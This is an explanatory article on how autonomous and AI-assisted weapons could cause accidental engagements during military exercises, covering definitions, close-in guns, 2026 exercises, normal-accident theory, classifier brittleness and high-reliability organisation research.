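# Accidental Engagement by Autonomous or AI-Assisted Weapons During Military Exercises

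## What counts as an accidental engagement, and where machines enter an exercise

An accidental engagement is an attack on a person or object that the responsible commander did not intend to attack. In military usage, an "engagement" is the whole attack, from when a sensor first detects the target to when the shell or missile arrives. Most writing on such accidents concerns war, but they also happen in military exercises, where forces rehearse for combat with real ships, aircraft and vehicles, and sometimes real ammunition, though nobody means to hurt anyone. Armed forces hit their own people in drills long before they had computers, but software now does more of the work of an engagement, and several countries more often bring such software to the same stretch of sea or ground.

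An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A supervised autonomous weapon can do the same while an operator watches and can stop it. In an AI-assisted weapon, software finds, classifies or ranks the targets and a person decides whether to fire. None of these terms means the same as "uncrewed". An uncrewed system is an aircraft, boat or vehicle with nobody aboard, and many of them do very little without a pilot at the other end of a radio link. (The reverse holds too: one of the most automatic weapons in service sits on the decks of warships with hundreds of people aboard.)

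These definitions stay close to the American ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. International forums long had no agreed definition. In early September 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons and sets out what limits should apply to them, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, but by October they had not published it. The American definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new definition should cover the software that combines sensor feeds and picks targets, as well as the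 drone or missile that strikes them.

### Accidents, collisions, misfires and misjudgements

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, uses "unintended engagement" to mean force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. "Accidental engagement" is narrower because it excludes collateral damage, such as when a bomb hits the right tank but also wrecks the house next door.

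A collision, such as an uncrewed boat losing its steering and hitting a frigate, is not an engagement, because no person or machine has attacked. The distinction is harder to draw for boats that carry a warhead and do their damage by ramming. Such a strike is an engagement if the boat's software identified the frigate as its target, but a collision if the rudder jammed, even though the damage may look the same. A misfire is a weapon going off, or failing to, because of a mechanical or electrical fault, with no target chosen.

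Accidental engagements are hardest to distinguish from deliberate attacks on a misjudged threat. In 1988, during a real confrontation in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 civilians aboard. The ship's officers intended to fire at that aircraft but were wrong about what it was. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, attributes the error to commanders being overloaded by simultaneous threats and suggests that better software for combining the data might have prevented it.

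Suppose software labels a friendly helicopter as an enemy drone, and an operator who sees only the label approves the shot. Someone intended to fire at the object behind that symbol on the screen, but nobody intended to attack a helicopter. It seems most useful to count this as an accidental engagement, because the error came from the machine, and to keep "misjudged threat" for cases like the Vincennes, where people formed the wrong belief themselves. Some real cases will be borderline under any definition. Misjudged threats can also occur during exercises. A captain who becomes convinced in the middle of a drill that a real attack has begun, and orders real fire, has made a misjudgement even if every machine on the ship worked perfectly.

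### From detection to impact

An engagement is a sequence, which navies call "detect to engage". *Introduction*, a naval weapons textbook chapter on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, illustrates it with a cruiser on alert. A receiver picks up a radar emission and matches it against a stored library. The ship's long-range radar finds a faint return on the same bearing, and other radars fix the aircraft's course, speed and height. The receiver classifies the emission as that of an attack aircraft. The aircraft's radar then switches from searching to tracking a single target, a sign that a missile launch is close. The officer on watch concludes under the rules of engagement that this shows hostile intent, selects a missile and authorises its release. Guidance commands steer the missile to its target.

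The basic steps are detect, track, identify, decide, fire and guide. In the textbook's scenario, machines do most of the sensing and all of the guiding, and a person interprets the information in between.

Much less of that middle remains in a close-in weapon system, an automatic ship gun that tracks and shoots at incoming missiles at short range. The US Navy first installed its version, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars called Phalanx, in 1980. The Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon system that performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment.

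A search radar sweeps the area around the ship and detects an object. A tracking radar follows it, and the computer works out its range, course and speed from successive measurements. The computer then classifies the track as a threat or not, based mainly on whether it is fast and heading for the ship, and much less on who owns it. In automatic mode the program then picks the target and opens fire. In manual mode it stops at a "recommend fire" signal, and an operator fires the gun. The gun shoots up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of continuous fire. The shells cannot be steered in flight, so the radar follows them as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim until the two meet. Finally, the system assesses whether it has destroyed the target.

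In automatic mode, the crew switches the gun on, watches it, and overrides it if something is wrong. The current version adds a camera and control stations that let operators identify a target by eye before engagement, according to the maker's page, RTX's *Last line of defense*. They may have little time to do this when a missile is seconds away. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes such guns as made for automated responses faster than humans can react.

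The table sets out who does each step in the three classes of weapon, once a person has activated it.

| Step | AI-assisted | Supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software, often alongside people | Software | Software |
| Track | Software | Software | Software |
| Identify | Software proposes, a person accepts or rejects | Software | Software |
| Decide | A person | Software, unless the operator stops it | Software |
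| Fire | On a person's order | Software, unless the operator stops it | Software |
| Guide | Usually software | Software; some weapons let the operator break off | Software |

Phalanx fits two of these columns. In manual mode it behaves as an AI-assisted weapon, if 1980s threat evaluation counts as AI, and in automatic mode as a supervised autonomous one. The hardware is the same in both modes; only a setting differs, and someone has to set it correctly and remember how they left it. Small drones can be just as ambiguous. The Hindustan Times points out that a drone that only holds a lock on a target its pilot chose can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own targets. An allied naval officer watching either kind of weapon from a distance could not tell its mode from its appearance.

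According to CNAS, a person using what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target or a specific group of targets before activating it, while an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets after a person activates it. "Semi-autonomous" is a broader category than "AI-assisted" because it includes homing missiles that fly to a chosen target unaided. Its limits are still fairly strict, because the Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank.

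American doctrine seems to be moving toward the greater autonomy shown on the right of the table. Bloomberg News reviewed targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance says that people initiate actions in current practice, and it describes future systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That reply can be consistent with the guidance, which describes AI initiating actions only in future systems.

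### Kinds of exercise, and how a drill differs from combat

Exercises differ most obviously in what the weapons fire. In a live-fire exercise, units fire real ammunition, so organisers clear the area of people and provide a target, typically a derelict ship or vehicle or a remotely controlled drone. In a simulated exercise, crews work at their consoles against computer-generated targets without firing anything. In a force-on-force exercise, real units manoeuvre against one another, firing blanks or only pretending to fire, and one side plays the enemy. Large exercises combine all three types over a couple of weeks.

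Aurora 26, which Sweden led in May 2026 with forces from 11 other countries, shows what force-on-force exercises look like now. The organisers invited 15 Ukrainian soldiers to play the opposing force. The Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game* (2026) describes how one of them tracked a Leopard 2 tank on the island of Gotland with a small reconnaissance drone. A soldier climbed out of the tank and fired at the drone with a machine gun, and the tank began to back away and raise its main gun. Soldiers at Aurora loaded blanks, but the defenders' attempts to jam the Ukrainians' drones were real, and jamming disrupts a radio link in the same way regardless of who does it or why. A person pilots these drones, so the accident to worry about is a human mistake. The risk is different if the jammed system is armed and has software that can take over when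 the link fails.

Who is present also matters. A force drilling alone shares one set of radios, codes and habits. A coalition exercise joins forces that may use different equipment and procedures, and whose crews may never have met. Some rivals drill within sight of one another without any joint plan. Taiwan held live-fire artillery drills on August 27, 2026. That month, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, China's military made 125 flights into the zone in which Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves, fewer than in August of 2024 or 2025.

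Most large drills mix real weapons with simulated threats. A destroyer that spends the morning defeating simulated missiles still carries live rounds, because it may have to defend itself on the way home. Friendly units play the enemy, and the better they do it, the more closely they match what the defenders or their software have learned to look for. Almost no real enemies are present. When a friendly aircraft flies an attack profile in a drill, a contact that behaves like an attacker is almost never hostile, though in war it often is. A live weapon that judges by behaviour is therefore likely to be wrong when it identifies a contact as hostile.

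CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979, lay anchored in deep water, listened for submarines, and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile one. It was a fully autonomous weapon. CNAS rates its risk of unintended engagement as extremely low, partly because the mine ignored surface ships and friendly submarines would know where the minefields lay and keep out. Exercises work against that last protection because they deliberately put friendly units in front of friendly sensors.

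The risk of an unintended engagement also has to be weighed differently in an exercise. The Department of Defense aims to reduce the probability of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It explains that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never engaging. That is sensible in war, where a ship can be lost because its gun does not fire, but in an exercise the same failure usually only disrupts an afternoon of training.

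### Telling friends apart, and holding fire

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange that can confirm friends but, despite its name, cannot identify foes. One platform sends an interrogation signal, and a transponder on the other returns a coded reply that marks its platform as friendly. A valid reply is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is only weak evidence that the contact is hostile. The transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes, or the contact may be a neutral or a small drone that never carried a transponder.

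What a unit may do about a contact that does not answer IFF depends on its weapons control status, the standing order that says when it may fire. NATO air defence uses three levels. Under "weapons hold", units fire only if they come under attack or receive a formal order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets they have confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, so any friendly aircraft that IFF fails to identify is a possible target. A friendly helicopter with a dead transponder would be protected under "weapons tight", because the unit could not confirm it as hostile, but not under "weapons free". An exercise can have two statuses at once, a simulated one for the scenario and a real one for the live weapons, and crews have to keep them separate for days.

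Training mode is meant to do the same job inside the machine. It lets a weapon system handle simulated targets and should prevent it from firing. Crews generally train on the equipment they will fight with, which helps them learn to use it. The U.S. Navy's (2023) job description for the sailors who run these systems includes operating weapon consoles in both tactical and training environments. Because the equipment is shared, simulated missiles look like real ones on screen by design, and safety depends on whatever separates the console from the firing circuit. A crew may believe the system is in training mode when it is live, or a simulated track may reach a weapon that can fire.

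### What took part in 2026

New weapons often first operate around other people's forces during exercises. The US Department of Defense defines "fielding" a weapon as putting it into operational use, as distinct from testing, exercises or experiments. The most novel autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Under that definition, such a weapon could take part in an exercise without the second approval.

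The most conspicuous newcomer of the year was an armed drone boat at Rim of the Pacific, or RIMPAC, the US Navy's large biennial exercise with dozens of partner nations. On July 17, off Hawaii, the Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32 drove a boat with an explosive warhead into the side of the former USS Peleliu, a decommissioned amphibious assault ship. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that it left a substantial hole at the waterline while a second boat filmed. The 16-foot craft is called the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC. Despite the name, operators can drive it manually, according to *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026). They can also give it a target to follow by radar, and can control boats singly or as a swarm. The Maritime Executive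 describes the unit "driving" the boat into the hull, which suggests remote control, but neither account states the mode. Even in radar-following mode a person would have chosen the target, so nothing published shows that it was an autonomous weapon as defined above.

A month earlier the same division had taken its boats to BALTOPS 2026, a NATO exercise in the Baltic, where they played the enemy so that allied navies could practise against a simulated drone-boat attack. It is again unclear which mode the boats operated in. The warship crews are at least as relevant here, because they had live close-in weapons aboard while they practised spotting and defeating small fast boats that belonged to an ally.

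At Salaknib 2026, an exercise with the Philippine Army, a US Army transport vessel carried Philippine troops and armoured vehicles to the port of Casiguran. From about six miles out, American soldiers sent uncrewed boats ahead of it. Military Times (2026) reports that the boats navigated autonomously and used onboard sensors to identify potential threats. They were used for surveillance, not to engage targets, and the report mentions no weapons. A company representative said that the boats' information had cut the commander's decision-making time from hours to seconds. If that is even partly accurate, boats like these would count as part of an AI-assisted weapon once their reports were used to direct gunfire.

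In the live-fire drills of August 27, Taiwanese units in the south and centre of the island used drones to find targets and pass them to the artillery, which did the shooting. ISW reads this as a lesson from Ukraine. It is unclear whether pilots flew the drones throughout, and whether software or a person recognised the targets. Chinese state media claimed that China's military had rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan's ports in December 2025, but the role of drones in that drill is unclear. In January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones, which the Hindustan Times describes as able to plan their own flight paths when an enemy jams them. This is autonomous flight, but it is unclear who or what would choose the swarm's targets. The footage showed a demonstration rather than a drill near Taiwanese forces.

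The clearest case of a machine choosing its own target comes from Sweden, also in a demonstration rather than an exercise. At Winter Demo 2026, the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors and Scaleout Systems, a Swedish AI start-up with 100,000 euros of NATO development funding, flew a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area before it strikes. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) reports that after someone pressed a button, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, detected and located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole sequence took under 320 seconds, with all the computing done on board. People had set the parameters beforehand, including what the headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) calls a "human-drawn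 map". Weapons that do this are already used in war, as a Russian drone's strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 showed.

The Swedish drone flew as a supervised autonomous weapon, because a pilot stood by to take over. But its makers promote it as needing no communications, and so able to keep working when jammed. If the link is lost, the pilot cannot take over. The drone is then no longer supervised and belongs one column to the right in the table, even though its software has not changed.

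## The case that autonomous weapons make such accidents hard to prevent

A supervised weapon that loses its radio link may keep attacking with nobody able to stop it. Some writers think such accidents are inherent in autonomous weapons, and that better engineering can make them rarer but never rule them out. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a CNAS paper, makes this case most fully. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reaches a similar view from the history of industrial accidents. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a white paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worries most about automated systems triggering one another.

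They argue that some failures will happen whatever the designers do, in forms nobody foresaw, and that a machine can then do more damage than a person would before anyone steps in. None of them says that these weapons will fail often, and Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one a person controls.

### Normal accidents

This view draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which argued that accidents are "normal" in some systems. Even if they are rare, they result from how the system is put together, so replacing one bad part would not remove the danger.

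Such a system is interactively complex, meaning that its parts affect one another in ways outside the planned sequence, often where operators cannot see. It is also tightly coupled, so a change in one part directly changes the next, with no slack in between. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes slack as time, visibility and the opportunity for people to intervene. When a complex system has plenty of slack, people have time to work out what is going on. A simple system without slack fails fast, but engineers can usually predict the failure and block it. Accidents become hard to prevent when a system is both complex and tightly coupled.

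Perrow's textbook case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre retells. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed and no water got through. A repair tag on another system covered the control panel light that showed the valve's position. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. According to UNIDIR, they disbelieved some instruments because the readings did not fit what they thought the plant could do.

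The relief valve was a safety device, and UNIDIR argues that such backups can add risks of their own. A backup is another part that can fail or affect other parts, and it makes the whole system harder to understand. It also tempts people to take more risks because they believe it will protect them.

### Two navies on one range

The theory applies easily to a naval drill. Suppose two allied frigates share a stretch of sea. Frigate A has its close-in gun in automatic mode, waiting for a fast target drone that will imitate a missile. Frigate B is flying a jet-powered surveillance drone. As part of the drill, A's crew jams radio links. B's drone loses contact and, as designed, flies to a recovery point that B's crew set that morning. Frigate A has since moved close to that point. The gun treats a fast drone coming straight at the ship as a threat and opens fire. A's crew could override it, but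 they have only a few seconds, and the approaching drone matches what they expect to see.

Frigate B lies beyond its own drone on the same bearing from A. Shells that miss the drone continue towards B, and A's tracking radar, following the drone, also reaches B. B's crew see splashes and get a warning that a fire-control radar is pointing at them, so they switch their own gun to automatic. The next fast object approaching them may be A's real target drone or a piloted aircraft.

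Nothing malfunctioned in this case. The closest thing to a mistake is an out-of-date recovery point, which would have been harmless on most days.

One safeguard is to forbid A's gun to fire towards B. Such a rule can work: Scharre describes an American land-based gun system, built to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, that automatically sets a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. But ships move, so A's gun needs B's current position, probably over a data link between the two navies. The jamming may cut that link too, and the safeguard would then fail just when the drone goes astray. Crews who trust the safeguard may also have sailed closer together than they otherwise would.

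Putting one control centre in charge of everything doesn't solve the problem either. In Perrow's theory, as summarised in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), centralising control makes a system less complex but couples it more tightly, and decentralising does the reverse. If every gun in a drill depends on one control centre, there are fewer unexpected interactions between ships, but an error at the centre reaches all of them.

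Crews have had accidents like this without any automation. On this view, automation removes the pause in which a person could catch the error. In manual mode, A's gun would have stopped at "recommend fire" and waited for a person to act. Scharre compares that person to a circuit breaker, because they keep one wrong attack from leading straight into the next.

### How much damage before someone regains control

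Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. This depends on the size of the warhead, the speed of engagements, the ammunition aboard, the area the weapon can reach, and the time someone takes to notice and act. The number of wrong shots is roughly the rate of fire multiplied by that delay, up to the capacity of the magazine. A Phalanx gun fires 75 rounds a second, so if it fires for ten seconds before a supervisor understands what is happening, it will have used 750 rounds, about half its magazine.

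To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and assumes they all have the same fault, a seeker that mistakes friendly objects for enemy ones.

| Weapon | How it finds a target | What the fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person launches it at a known or likely radar; it flies for about four and a half minutes | One wrong hit at most; the crew can stop launching |
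| Harpy, a loitering munition | It searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours | One wrong hit, but a better chance of finding something wrong to hit; those already in the air may be beyond recall |
| Hypothetical drone with a person approving each attack | It searches a wide area and sends its finds back | One missile goes astray, then the controller stops |
| Hypothetical autonomous drone | It searches a wide area and attacks by itself | One wrong hit after another until its missiles run out |

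This comparison is the hardest part of the case to dismiss because the fault is the same in every row, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether machines or people identify targets better.

In exercises, this argument applies more strongly to some weapons than to others. The supervised weapons that Scharre describes as in service sit on crewed ships, vehicles and bases, where someone can walk over and disable them. Operators can disable an armed uncrewed boat a few miles away only through its radio link.

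### Copies that fail together

When one soldier misreads a silhouette and fires, the soldier in the next trench may still read it correctly. Scharre argues that this variety protects an army, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same error at the same time. Copies of one program share the same flaws, so they could all make the same error at once and cause what Scharre calls "mass fratricide".

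Engineers call this a common-cause (or common-mode) failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that look independent. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid power and the resulting tsunami flooded twelve of the thirteen backup generators.

In a hypothetical example, ten ships meet the same unfamiliar helicopter, and each crew, judging independently, has a 1% chance of wrongly firing at it. The chance that at least one crew fires is about 10%, and the chance that all ten do is almost zero. If identical software decides for all ten ships instead, with a 1% chance that the helicopter triggers a flaw in it, the chance of any accident drops to 1%, but all ten ships fire if it happens. The average number of wrong attacks is the same, one tenth of an attack per helicopter. Identical software therefore makes accidents rarer but much worse, and a long record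 without accidents is a poorer guide to how bad the first one will be.

Real cases lie somewhere in between. Ten ships track a helicopter from ten angles, so their software does not receive identical data. People are also less independent than the example assumes. After Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, US Army investigators criticised a whole community of operators for trusting the system without question. Few exercises have many live autonomous weapons switched on at once, which limits how far a shared flaw could spread. Still, allies may bring guns of the same model, which share the same flaws, or different models that nobody has tried together.

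### Why testing runs out

A navy cannot completely test even its own software. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code as an industry average, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Most would never matter. But in 2007, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. Nobody had tested how the software would handle the crossing.

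Testing becomes far harder when a second party's system is involved. If two systems can each be in a thousand relevant states, testers face a million combinations, and a third such system raises the number to a billion. Testers would also need the other party's software. Scharre points out that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, since an opponent who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Allies presumably share more, but they too have reasons to keep targeting software secret.

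Eckersley calls the interactions between such systems "extremely complex, impossible to model", and thinks those between the systems of opposing nations are the most dangerous. Automation increases the number of systems that can react to one another faster than people can follow. Machine learning adds systems whose behaviour is hard to reason about and may change as training continues. The white paper names Phalanx among the weapons that already respond automatically, and warns that adding AI to such weapons would make a failure that spreads more likely.

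Scharre and Eckersley both cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. Regulators have since relied on automatic trading halts. Scharre observes that nobody can call time out in a war. In a drill, control staff can order everyone to cease fire. But a spoken order may take longer than the twenty seconds in which a close-in gun empties its magazine, and the staff have no authority over a rival's ship shadowing the drill. Eckersley also notes that markets can recover from a crash, which may not be true of a chain of automated attacks.

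### Learned classifiers in unfamiliar places

Much of this argument would also apply to conventional software. Classifiers, programs that learn from examples to identify what a sensor detects, add another weakness, usually called brittleness. Eckersley wrote in 2018 that they behave unpredictably when shown something new and typically cannot tell that it is new. *AI and International Security*, a later UNIDIR report by Puscas, gives the example of a program that has learned from thousands of pictures of ships but still misses one when the weather changes.

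In 2016, UNIDIR illustrated the problem with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that was supposed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this problem in a network trained to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken on sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly identified the vehicle in 96.8% of held-out images from those scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes, where guessing would give 2.5%. A network trained on the same images with the vehicle blanked out still scored 75.6% in the familiar scenes, so the ground alone was enough to identify most of the vehicles. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better on new scenes, scoring 16.8%.

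Another of Shaya's experiments comes closer to a coalition exercise. The network had training images of most vehicle types from the test angle, but for a few types it had only images taken from a much shallower or steeper angle. It recognised 9.0% of those few and mostly mislabelled them as types with better image coverage. When no type had images from the test angle, the figure was 22.4%. A navy's library may well cover likely enemies thoroughly and an ally's newest boat hardly at all. If the same thing happens there, the system would mistake the ally's boat for an enemy's.

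These are research networks that must always pick a name from a list, and no navy has to field them unchanged. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose image model, without special training, on military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. The model scored 81%, 88% and 45%, depending on the quality of the video. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, found that larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy on new terrain than smaller ones.

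The best counter-evidence comes from ordinary traffic. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) tested a classifier that can withhold a label when its confidence is low. On new roadside images it stayed accurate for cars, SUVs and pickup trucks. It did worse on minivans, but almost entirely because it withheld a label for 25% of them, up from 2.4%, and not because it mislabeled them. That is the right way for a weapon to fail in a drill. Brittleness therefore need not lead to a wrong attack, provided that designers let the software return "unknown" and never treat "unknown" as hostile.

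A weapon that performs well in one exercise area may also perform badly in another. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeatedly adjusting a weapon to suit its test site can make it perform worse elsewhere, even in environments that its training data covered. Their example is a system validated only in temperate Europe that underperforms in the tropics or East Asia.

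### What this would mean for exercises

UNIDIR and Eckersley do not discuss exercises. Scharre mentions them only in passing, noting for example that the Patriot's poor ability to identify friendly aircraft had shown up in many training exercises before 2003 and nobody had fixed it. Applying their argument to drills therefore means extrapolating from nuclear plants, stock markets and combat.

Applied to exercises, this argument leaves organisers two options: switch off autonomous attack functions for the whole exercise, or keep systems with those functions out of one another's reach. Scharre holds that only a strong military need can justify the risk, and an exercise rarely needs a weapon to choose and attack a target by itself. UNIDIR raises the option of a ban or moratorium, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the weapons, though it considers the prospects poor. Eckersley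 goes furthest and would keep machine learning out of target selection and fire control altogether. The white paper also advises against having people in effect make choices on an algorithm's recommendation, which would rule out many AI-assisted weapons too.

Keeping systems apart in peacetime means that they first interact in war, when nobody can stop to investigate. A compromise is to let the automatic functions run against one another with the guns unable to fire, but that relies on keeping simulation and reality apart. Scharre recounts that in 1979 a training tape left in a computer at the North American air defence command led officers to believe at first that a Soviet attack was under way.

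The theory's main weakness is that it does not give an accident rate. An accident that is "inevitable over a long enough time" could happen every year or every five hundred years, and an exercise planner would treat those very differently. Some organisations have run complex and dangerous machinery for decades with few accidents. The US Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then started a strict safety programme, and said in 2003 that it had not lost any submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same rigour to every autonomous weapon. UNIDIR doubts that such rigour would be enough, because even careful operators can do little about a weapon that works mostly out of their sight.

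## The case that design, training and procedure can keep the risk low

The US Navy's submarine record suggests that people can make a dangerous activity much safer without simplifying the machinery. Several writers think the same could be true of automated weapons. They accept that some accidents will happen but think the rate depends mostly on how a military builds, buys and operates its weapons. If they are right, exercise organisers have ways to reduce the risk other than switching off every automated weapon.

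### Fewer misidentifications, and a process around the weapon

The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise the government, makes the boldest claim. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), it argues that AI-enabled weapons could reduce accidental engagements if people design, test and use them properly. Misidentification is the leading cause of inadvertent engagements in combat, so software that recognises targets better should prevent some of them. This argument is about the technology's potential, not a measured comparison between machines and crews.

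CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. It also describes a case in 2011 in which soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass for armed men and fired on them. In the 2003 campaign in Iraq, by its count, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties. These numbers come from combat and leave out the occasions when soldiers correctly held fire, so they can't show that software would have done better. But they make it hard to assume that an engagement is safe because a person makes the final decision.

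CNA mainly argues that the risk can be reduced before that decision, when planners choose where to put the batteries and which routes friendly aircraft will fly home, and when commanders decide who shares information with whom. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan did more of its checking at these earlier stages, for instance by first learning what normal civilian activity in an area looked like. The civilian casualties it caused then fell, with no apparent harm to its missions. CNA also identifies five points before one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns at which someone could have made it less likely, including when planners decided not to set up corridors for returning aircraft.

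Exercises suit this approach better than wars do, because organisers know months ahead who is coming and what they will fly. In the earlier example of the two frigates, a planner could have prevented the accident by checking the drone's recovery point against the ships' planned movements.

CNA's own evidence also shows that the process around a weapon can add errors. Over one period in Afghanistan, drones had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their sharp cameras and small weapons. CNA blames a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and a belief in the drones' precision that led forces to adopt inadequate procedures. A weapon's reputation for accuracy could also lead to inadequate procedures in an exercise.

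In *AI and Autonomy in War*, another CNA paper, Lewis (2018) also counts the years before a weapon reaches the troops as a safeguard. A major American acquisition programme takes 91 months on average to deliver a usable system, and Lewis regards the slowness as partly deliberate, because each stage gives testers a chance to find faults. Exercises are also part of this process, since operators who trust a system too much can learn its limits by using it in a drill and then seeing data on its actual performance. Some Army units tried unfamiliar equipment at a training centre before they deployed, which gave them a better understanding of what it could and could not do.

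Finding faults during exercises supports the case for safe weapons in war more than the case for safe exercises. If a military uses drills to find some faults, the weapons in those drills have not yet passed every check. This matters mainly when the guns can fire.

Lewis concedes that many mix-ups in military operations do no harm because people keep talking and eventually notice them, and that people lose this chance when a weapon operates out of contact. Lewis also concedes that a system that keeps learning may come to differ from the version that passed its tests.

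### What carrier decks and submarines have that a coalition may lack

High-reliability organisation theory tries to explain why some organisations have so few accidents with machinery that Perrow would expect to cause them. Dietterich (2018) summarises their habits in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. They study near misses, and treat a long period without problems as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They apply different kinds of expertise to any unusual event, keep a few people watching the whole operation, practise improvising, and let anyone raise an alarm and stop work.

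Much of this case comes from research aboard American aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how a carrier stops a landing aircraft with a cable. Sailors in separate compartments set four braking engines for the aircraft's weight, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a mistake. By April 1987, sailors on USS Enterprise had made about a million of these settings over 250,000 landings, with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and nobody is penalised for a false alarm.

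Carriers are safe even though most of their crew members are not experienced. Almost the whole crew turns over about every forty months, and about half the officers leave each year. Rochlin and colleagues think this turnover helps, because everyone is always teaching or learning and few people have time to become complacent. Their argument is the theory's best answer to the worry about new users.

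But a carrier's newcomers all join one navy. They share ranks, language and procedures, and they learn from long-serving petty officers who have done the job on similar ships. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* explains that high-reliability organisations can let junior people make decisions because a strong common culture keeps those decisions consistent. A coalition has much less of this common culture. A sailor from one country may be formally allowed to stop the drill but still hesitate to interrupt another country's admiral. The same guide lists limited use of trial and error among the traits of these organisations, but troops take new equipment to exercises in large part to learn by trial and error.

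Preparation is the other difficulty. One carrier in the 1987 study had its pre-deployment training cut by two weeks to save money, and had to finish it during a demanding exercise at sea. The crew managed, but the researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. If losing two weeks of training matters for a single ship with one crew, a coalition that assembles for two weeks is probably much less prepared than the theory requires.

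The carrier research is also narrow in scope. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original studies covered parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations, and a carrier has many other tasks, including weapons handling. Deciding whether an unknown contact is an enemy is a different kind of problem from setting the arresting gear for an aircraft of known weight.

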